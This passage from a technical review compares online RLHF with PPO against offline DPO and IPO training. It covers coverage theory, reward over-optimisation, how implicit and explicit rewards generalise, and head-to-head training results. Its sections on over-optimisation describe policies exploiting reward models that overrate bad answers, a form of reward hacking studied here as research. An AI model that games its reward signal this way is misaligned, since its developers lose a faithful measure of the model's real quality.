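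The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) takes this small gap as a sign that fresh answers help mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and much less on open-ended ones. This interpretation does not fit the rest of Tang and colleagues' results very well, since summaries and helpful replies are also open-ended and had the largest gaps.

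### Better data, better classifiers, another loss and larger models

Shuffling also moves some of the weak answers from early in the online run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a dataset of uniformly strong answers. The final online policy wrote both answers in every pair, and the judge labelled each pair. Offline training on this dataset barely improved on the starting model.

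Tang and colleagues consider this a failure of existing theory, which they read as predicting that offline training should improve on whatever policy wrote the data. But the objective in that theory also penalises drift from the reference model, so if the strong policy has drifted far, the best policy under the objective could be worse than the strong one. The researchers suggest that the prediction failed because the strong policy gives meaningful probability to only a small part of all possible answers. That is a coverage problem, because the dataset shows which of two strong answers is better, but not that either is better than the weaker answers the starting model usually gives.

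Further tests support this interpretation. Pairing answers from an early and a late stage of the online run increased the difference in quality within each pair but did not help much. Results improved when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

Another possibility was that the proxy is better than the policies at telling good answers from bad. It did classify its training pairs more accurately, getting 70% to 90% right, while the offline policies, used as classifiers through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also more accurate than the policies on answers from the online run, though its accuracy fell as the run moved away from the original data.

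Better classification did not make a policy write better answers. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the dataset's preference pairs had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet classified slightly less than half of those pairs correctly. No policy ranked its own answers significantly better than chance. The probability of the dataset's preferred answers fell in every kind of run, though most in the offline ones.

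Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair. Offline training still did worse than online training, except on Chatbot Arena, but this time offline training on the shuffled pairs matched the online runs. Coverage therefore explains the difference quite well for this loss. A likely reason is that imitation directly raises the probability of the stored answers, which leaves less probability for other answers. IPO, in contrast, can reach its target gap while both stored answers become less likely.

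A final test used larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three datasets, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training as the policy grew, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference between online and offline training in larger models than in the main experiment, and even the largest policy tested was small by 2026 standards.

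### Does the shuffled-data test contradict the coverage theorems?

Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the advantage of online training, while Raheja and Pochhi use the theorems to explain why PPO does better than DPO when the preference data are not diverse. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "coverage" has a different meaning in each. In the shuffled-data test, it means which answers are in the dataset, while in the theorems it is a limit on how much more often a policy can give an answer than the reference model does.

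A record of one online run contains only answers from the policies that the run passed through, so it does not provide coverage in the second sense. A policy trained on the shuffled pairs takes a different path and may come to favour answers that the online run never produced. Online training would soon sample those answers and have the proxy label them, but offline training cannot detect them.

Shuffling also weakens the control of drift. Multiplying out the IPO loss gives

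(βg − ½)² = β²g² − βg + ¼.

The term −βg rewards a wider gap, while β²g² restrains the policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier result about this squared term. If both answers are fresh samples from the current policy, reducing the average of g² moves the policy in exactly the same direction as reducing its KL divergence from the reference model. The DPO loss contains a similar term, at least near the start of training. With stored answers, the equivalence between reducing g² and reducing KL divergence breaks down as the policy drifts.

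Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of about 0.5 each and a third answer one in a million, and the policy has drifted to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. If the stored pairs contain only the first two answers, g is 0, because both have become ten times less likely, and the squared term does not correct the drift. With fresh samples, 18% of pairs would contain the third answer and one of the others. Their log-ratios differ by about 16, so g² is about 256, and the loss would push strongly against the third answer.

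The problem can also arise when no answers are missing from the data. In a simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, the reference model gave all four possible answers a substantial probability. When β was small and the policy had moved far from the reference model, the squared term computed on the reference model's answers could even push in the opposite direction to the KL penalty, because the data contained those answers in the wrong proportions for the current policy.

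The shuffled-data test doesn't refute the coverage theorems, because it keeps the online run's answers but removes much of the control over drift that gives RLHF its advantage in those theorems. Song and colleagues tested that control more directly by comparing DPO with HyPO, their variant of DPO that adds a drift penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge.

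| | Win rate | KL divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 45 |
| HyPO, 1.4 billion parameters | 46.4% | 27 |
| DPO, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 69 |
| HyPO, 2.8 billion parameters | 50.5% | 49 |

Controlling drift thus improved the answers without any new judgements about quality, although HyPO's win rates were still below those reported for PPO.

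But the amount of drift cannot be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues' online policies were better even at the same KL divergence. This is consistent with the theorems, which limit how bad a policy within a given KL ball can be but allow policies within that limit to differ in quality. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues warned against this use because a policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to quality, and they found that PPO needed a much larger divergence than picking the best of many samples to achieve a similar gain. More of the drift in offline training may consist of such unrelated changes. Comparing the methods at their peaks avoids this problem, and online training had the higher peak.

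Swamy and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that poor control of drift accounts for the whole gap. SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. And online methods can still do better on tasks where staying close to the reference model has little value.

A more recent theoretical paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), treats coverage as something that changes during training. As the policy improves, it produces better answers, which better cover the policy that training is trying to reach. The paper also proves a worst-case lower bound on the error of any purely offline method. The bound depends on how well the original answers cover that policy. On this view, both sides are partly right, because coverage matters and online training keeps improving it through fresh sampling.

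### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Unlike in the two earlier experiments, the judge had not labelled the training data, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the human labellers.

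For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When β was small, most runs with the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing.

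The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO drifted less than the other two losses at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. The main experiment by Tang and colleagues used IPO with a policy of only 770 million parameters, so part of the decline they saw offline may be due to the model's small size.

The usual training measurements did not show when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about classifiers. As the probability of preferred answers fell, win rates at first improved and only later declined, so the fall alone did not show when to stop either.

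Some of the over-optimisation involved answer length. Implicit rewards correlated more strongly with length in smaller models than in larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely on simple features when they extend their preferences to new answers. Correcting the loss for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the many policies that fit the same data. Suppose one label prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy changes both probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the policy can minimise the loss by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving almost all its probability to a third answer that is not in the data. This example avoids Song and colleagues' objection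 to an earlier one, which was that it needed one answer to win every time. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Giving stored answers the weights of fresh ones

Nguyen and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2025 with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. A gold reward model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and also judged the results. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants meant to prevent over-optimisation still over-optimised, with win rates that peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell. Only χPO, which has the stronger chi-squared penalty, avoided this.

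The researchers proposed importance sampling as a remedy. For each stored answer, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference model, then multiply the ratios for the two answers in a pair. They clip this product to prevent extreme values and use it as the pair's weight in the DPO loss. Pairs that the current policy is much less likely to write than the reference model therefore count for little. Without clipping, the weighted loss has the same average as a loss on fresh answers from the current policy, provided the reference model gives every relevant answer some probability.

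With β = 0.01, the weighted version stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and showed no decline over two passes through the data. This was partly because most weights shrank during training, so the policy learned less and less from the stored pairs, much as if training had stopped early. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was small, from 5.8% to 6.3%, and χPO did slightly better at 6.9%.

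This method uses no new answers or labels, so its success suggests that some offline over-optimisation comes from how the loss weights the answers already in the data. Weighting cannot help with answers absent from the data. Nguyen and colleagues did not include an online run, so it is unclear how much the method would narrow the gap that Tang and colleagues found.

### PPO can over-optimise more than DPO

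Gao and colleagues studied PPO but no offline method, Tang and colleagues used IPO for both the online and offline arms, and the later experiments on DPO did not include PPO. Their curves show that both approaches over-optimise, but not whether RLHF with PPO or DPO does so first.

The answer probably depends on the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared PPO with DPO on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. DPO improved on the original model and beat PPO, which severely over-optimised. According to the paper, PPO explored answers that the reward model scored wrongly, whereas DPO used no reward model during training. Sampling fresh answers exposes a policy's drift only if the reward model gives bad answers low scores. If it scores them too highly, PPO will find and reinforce them.

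## Tests of the learned rewards on unfamiliar prompts and answers

RLHF can benefit from new answers only if the reward model scores them accurately, even though they differ from the answers it was trained on. Researchers can test this without reinforcement learning. They train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language model, and count how often each gives the preferred answer the higher score in pairs that neither was trained on. The DPO policy's score is its implicit reward. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

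The new pairs can differ from the training pairs in two ways. In a prompt shift, the prompts are of a different kind, such as news articles to summarise instead of Reddit posts. In an answer shift, the prompts are of the same kind but a different model wrote the answers. RLHF can avoid a prompt shift during training by reusing the prompts in its preference data, but it can't avoid an answer shift, because the policy writes every answer and keeps changing. Ordinary DPO never uses its implicit reward to score new answers. But if that reward ranks two new answers wrongly, training has raised the worse one's probability relative to the better one's.

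### A gap that opens outside the training data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this test with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three datasets (UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, or Chatbot Arena votes) and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of runs on the held-out pairs, and over 90% of the time on the other datasets.

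The table shows by how many points the explicit reward was more accurate. The first number in each cell is for the training dataset and the second is the average for the other five.

| Trained on | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 2.7 / 3.6 | 2.6 / 1.3 | −0.1 / 2.8 |
| Anthropic data | 0.0 / 4.4 | −3.6 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 4.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.7 / 3.0 | −2.1 / 1.0 | −2.3 / 2.0 |

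These datasets mix both kinds of shift, so Lin and colleagues added two settings that separate them, using Gemma-2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For the answer shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse in both. Across all five settings, its accuracy was on average 3 points lower and at most 7 points lower.

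Both methods lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the loss is much larger than the gap between them. When Gemma-2B was trained on UltraFeedback, its explicit reward's accuracy fell from 77.5% on familiar data to 65.6% on unfamiliar data, and its implicit reward's fell from 74.8% to 62.0%. An explicit reward model therefore judges unfamiliar answers more accurately, but still not very well.

However, the Gemma-2B implicit reward trained on Chatbot Arena beat the explicit reward by about a point on two of the five other datasets. It also led by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models. With the other two training datasets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

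A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), reports a similar result for a later model. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, an open model trained with DPO, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while several explicit reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 62% and 70%. But those models learned from different data, so the type of reward may not explain the difference in scores.

### Using each reward to label new answers

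Lin and colleagues then tested whether the difference affects a trained policy. They ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. The policy generated eight answers to each new prompt, and DPO then trained on the best and worst of them, as ranked by a reward. One version used the explicit reward model, and the other used the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. Both rewards were learned from the same UltraFeedback pairs. They measured each version by its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

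| Win rate (%) | Before DPO | Offline DPO | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

After two rounds, the explicit reward improved on the result of offline DPO by 3.8 points, and the implicit reward improved on it by 1.0. Both versions used fresh answers, so most of the improvement depended on which reward labelled them. The comparison covers one small model on one benchmark, and nearly all the gain came in the first round.

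### Reliance on particular words

In a 2025 paper on implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the last step of the calculation. The explicit reward depends on the hidden embedding of the whole answer, while the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens.

To see what follows, suppose that training freezes the hidden embeddings and changes only the last layer, as the researchers assume in their theory. The model must say whether it agrees with a statement, and the one training pair prefers "yes" to "no". DPO raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount, and leaves every other logit alone. The other tokens' probabilities change only because the total must remain 1. In the explicit reward model, an answer gains if its hidden embedding is closer to that of "yes" than to that of "no". Suppose that one number in the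 embedding records agreement, with values of 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −0.9 for "nope" and −1 for "no". A small training step then has these effects, with each reward on its own arbitrary scale:

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.50 | +0.65 | +2.0 |
| "no" | 0.15 | −1.35 | −2.0 |
| "certainly" | 0.30 | −0.35 | +1.8 |
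| "nope" | 0.05 | −0.35 | −1.8 |

Both rewards rank the training pair correctly. The explicit reward also ranks "certainly" above "nope", while the implicit reward leaves them tied. More generally, Razin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, for one-token answers with frozen embeddings, an implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training data, however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the embeddings of good and bad answers already differ in a consistent direction.

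Real training also changes the embeddings, which is how a preference for "No" over "Never" could make "Yes" more likely in the experiments on displacement. Unseen tokens then need not stay tied, but they may move in the wrong direction. For longer answers, the theory involves comparing each token of a new answer with each token of the training answers. If two different tokens are both plausible in the same place, raising one tends to lower the other. This is often true of synonyms, so rewarding one way of making a point can lower the reward for another.

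The researchers first tested this with four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training, both rewards ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

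That is far worse than guessing, possibly because of the wording. Half of the rejected training answers began with "My judgement", and both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response". A reward that relies on individual tokens could have learned to penalise "My" at the start of an answer. If so, the result supports the theory, but the 2% figure depends on the phrases chosen and does not estimate how implicit rewards handle paraphrases in general. Ren and Sutherland's measurements on paraphrases also suggest that DPO generalises to new wording to some extent.

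### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For what they called token-level shifts, they told GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test answers, keeping the meaning but reusing as few of the original words as possible, and they also translated the answers into French and Spanish. For domain shifts, they used pairs about mathematics and code.

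| Accuracy (%) | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics, from RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code, from RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit reward did better wherever the subjects stayed the same and the wording changed. The implicit reward was clearly better on code and one of the mathematics sets, and it averaged 72.0% over the three domain shifts, against 62.1% for the explicit reward. Reliance on tokens cannot explain the implicit reward's advantage there, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to later work.

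A second version of the experiment used 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. Both rewards reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in a different form, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. On code, the implicit reward led by 74.0% to 60.4%, as it had in the first version. Neither reward's training carried over to general chat, where both did slightly worse than guessing.

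With UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was more than 10 points ahead even on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues had found the methods about equal. The much smaller training set used here may explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues used datasets of 22,000 to 340,000 comparisons. Shi and colleagues also found that the explicit reward's advantage grew as the number of comparisons fell, as their sparse-reward theory predicts.

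The two studies' results also conflict on reasoning. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the implicit model scored 71.7%, whereas Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward more accurate on the mathematics and code pairs from the same benchmark. When Lin and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit model scored higher, at 73.6% against 62.0%. Which reward handles an unfamiliar subject better evidently depends on the training data, but nobody has shown how.

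### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues had already used Hamiltonian cycles to reject the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the network must also learn to write good answers. They tested two other possible causes with modified reward models. An implicit reward uses the hidden embedding at every step of the answer, including early steps where the meaning is incomplete, so they trained an explicit reward on the embeddings of all the tokens. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change accounted for the gap, and different learning rates and values of β did not change the pattern.

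A third kind of reward model helps narrow down the cause. A language model receives a prompt and an answer, along with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. This score is also a token probability, but for the verdict rather than the answer. The researchers found that such models coped with changes of wording much as ordinary explicit reward models did. Robustness to rewording therefore seems to depend less on whether a score comes from token probabilities than on whether it depends on the probability of the answer's own words.

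Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, suggest that implicit rewards are also too flexible. The final layer of an explicit reward model has one weight for each number in the hidden embedding, whereas a language model's final layer has that many weights for every token in its vocabulary. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the implicit reward memorised them completely, while the explicit reward did no better than chance. Such flexibility can lead a model to fit the noise in human labels. But both models had the same optimisation settings, so the explicit one may have needed more training to memorise the labels.

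Their main comparison closely matches RLHF, because the answers came from the models in training. They took Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, fitted both rewards to the same labels from a larger judge model, and used each reward to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly sampled answers. The explicit reward was more accurate at every number of answers tested.

### How much a few points of accuracy matter

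Researchers use ranking accuracy because it is easy to measure, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) already questioned whether accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts how good the trained policy will be. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran full RLHF training and had people judge the resulting policies, to find out which of 12 measures predicted the judges' preferences. Tang and colleagues found little relation between how well their offline policies ranked stored pairs and the quality of the text those policies wrote.

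Whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness in training depends on how training uses the reward. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. They then had Tulu 3 8B, before any preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. Benchmark accuracy correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers.

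The benchmark predicted the results of PPO much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train copies of the same starting model, then measured each copy's average score on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, at about the level of a DPO model trained on the same preference data. On that evidence, a gap of 3 points on the benchmark would hardly matter. The reward model's origin had a larger effect, as results dropped sharply when it started from a different post-trained model than the policy, even if it scored well on the benchmark.

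In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning because it depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy learns from their size. If a policy gives three answers equally often, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 change it 100 times as much in the first training step as rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, although the ranking is the same. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help if the reward model used most of its range for answers that the policy almost never gives and scored the likely ones nearly the same.

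Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, the spread of the scores over the policy's own answers. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality more slowly than one that ranks almost everything wrongly, if the inaccurate one gives a very high score to some good answer.

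The tests used Pythia-2.8B, a simulated judge and a simpler algorithm related to PPO. Some reward models learned from the policy's own answers, some from UltraFeedback's stored answers, and some from a mixture. The researchers also built a reward model that ranked answers exactly as the judge did but gave them scores that were closer together.

| Reward model's training answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
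|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All stored | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Judge's ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but was built to make learning slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy became more important later, as less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and some runs over-optimised. The third row matters most for tests of generalisation, because the trained reward model that did best on stored answers did worst on the answers it would have to score.

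Explicit rewards have an advantage over implicit ones by this standard too. In the UltraFeedback experiment on paraphrases and new subjects, the average difference between the scores of two answers on familiar data was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. Explicit rewards also had the larger difference on the domain shifts, 0.81 against 0.73, even though they were less accurate there. The answers came from datasets, not from a policy in training, so these differences are only a rough indication of how quickly a policy would learn.

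Lin and colleagues' version of iterative DPO uses the scores only to pick the best and worst answers, so it doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Ranking accuracy may therefore matter more than it does in PPO, which would help explain why a modest difference in accuracy came with a visible difference in the policies.

### Right rankings for the wrong reasons

Work from 2026 confirms that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of the policies trained on those models with PPO, and found rank correlations of only 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that accuracy weights all mistakes equally, although they affect training differently. For instance, a wrong score for an answer that the policy never gives does no harm.

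In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The reward models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

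Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward models making correct choices for bad reasons. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and the better of two replies is the sympathetic one. A reward model may choose that reply because it has bullet points. The choice is correct, but a policy trained on the reward could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasons and found them unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices on one benchmark, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The differences on the other two benchmarks were also large.

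A reward that relies on particular words may also rank most test pairs correctly and still mislead a policy that learns to produce those words. A gap of 3 points in average accuracy could therefore understate the difference between explicit and implicit rewards in training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that a reward model's weakest results predict the trained policy better than its average does.

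Zhang and colleagues tested explicit and implicit rewards without generating new answers. They used a reward model to estimate the probability that each stored answer would win, then trained the policy to match both those probabilities and the original labels. With Pythia-2.8B and an explicit reward, the average win rate against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers rose from 63.3% for ordinary DPO to 68.0%. Three rounds of iterative DPO reached 72.7%, so the explicit reward's judgements of the old answers gave about half of that improvement. When the policy was trained on the estimated probabilities alone, an implicit reward gave worse results than an explicit one.

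That benefit depends on the quality of the labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of them, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, 54.4% against 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the explicit reward model had little to learn from, and three rounds of training on its choices reduced the win rate to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for ordinary DPO on the same labels.

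## Full training comparisons on language models

Tests of learned rewards don't measure the policy, which is what people use. Several groups have trained the same starting model with both DPO and RLHF to compare the results. In the 2024 experiments PPO usually did better, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than 40, but the largest gaps came from comparisons that also changed something other than the training method. Studies from 2026 found several cases where DPO did better on unfamiliar prompts. Most of these models had between 7 and 34 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

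The results also depend on whether "beyond the preference data" means new answers to familiar prompts, answers better than those in the data, answers the starting model rarely gives, or unfamiliar prompts.

### New answers to familiar prompts

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both answers to a prompt were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred; otherwise the safer one did. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They scored the results with two models released with the dataset, measuring helpfulness relative to an existing model, Beaver.

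| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

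When both methods started from the Alpaca model, PPO finished 44 points ahead of DPO on safety. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the dataset beforehand reduced the gap to 28 points, because it helped DPO a great deal and PPO very little. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists the ability to learn from answers written by any model as an advantage of DPO. In this comparison, learning from the dataset's answers hurt DPO because they differed from the Alpaca model's own.

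The choice of pairs mattered too. A pair of two unsafe answers trains DPO to favour one of them. Removing these pairs made the policy safer, and also more helpful than PPO from the Alpaca model. Also removing the pairs of two safe answers made it safer still, but helpfulness fell because those pairs held the only helpfulness labels. In their main results, Xu and colleagues compare PPO with this last version of DPO. The safety gap is under 4 points, but the helpfulness gap is large.

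In each round of iterative DPO, a learned reward model labelled new answers, and the previous round's policy served as the reference model. Safety reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. With the older Llama-1-7B, iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO, at 100.0% against 98.6%. Training on new answers with learned labels therefore closed the safety gap, but helpfulness stayed well below PPO's in both models. The scores may be biased somewhat towards PPO, because they come from reward models that could share some errors with the one used to train it.

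The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answer won 42% of comparisons with DPO's and lost 30%, with 28% ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a still smaller difference. They trained Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets, using the same comparisons for both methods. The table shows PPO's lead over DPO in points, and the average covers 11 benchmarks.

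| Preference data | Average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −2.7 | 12.1 |
| Anthropic data | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 0.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | −2.5 | 2.3 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, and the overall difference was statistically significant. But DPO was more truthful on four of the five, and PPO's lead on safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO, apparently because the site's voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. PPO's lead there means that it picked up less of an undesirable preference, which is hardly evidence that it learns preferences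 better.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Using DPO alone, Ivison and colleagues tried 14 datasets and got averages from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model. When they repeated the comparison of methods with Llama 3 8B, PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9 and DPO scored 64.1 (one sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its table shows PPO ahead).

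The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. This may explain part of PPO's lead in reasoning. Training on the policy's own answers could strengthen useful behaviour like this even if it is rare in the preference data.

### Answers better than those in the data

Both methods can beat the answers they learned from. On Anthropic's data, with GPT-4 as the judge, Xu and colleagues' PPO policy beat the dataset's preferred answers by 57% to 22%, and their DPO policy beat them by 55% to 24%. The two policies differ much less on this measure than when compared directly with each other. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that one DPO policy based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries of Reddit posts that beat the human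 reference summaries 88% of the time.

These results show that DPO can do more than match its data. They don't show that either method produces answers better than the best in the dataset, because each comparison uses only one stored answer to the same prompt. That answer can be easy to beat, since it only had to be preferred to one other.

### Programs that the starting model rarely writes

The most striking result in Xu and colleagues' paper comes from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Their starting model, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, wrote 1,000 programs for each problem. The researchers ran these on the problem's public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems, the PPO-trained model solved 22.4%, and the DPO-trained model solved none. After one pass through the data, the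 DPO model was writing a lot of meaningless code.

This comparison provides little evidence about learned rewards, because PPO did not use a learned reward. Instead, a program ran each of the policy's answers on test cases and rewarded those that passed. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. PPO received new and almost perfect information about its own programs throughout training, so the argument that sampling adds no new judgements does not apply here.

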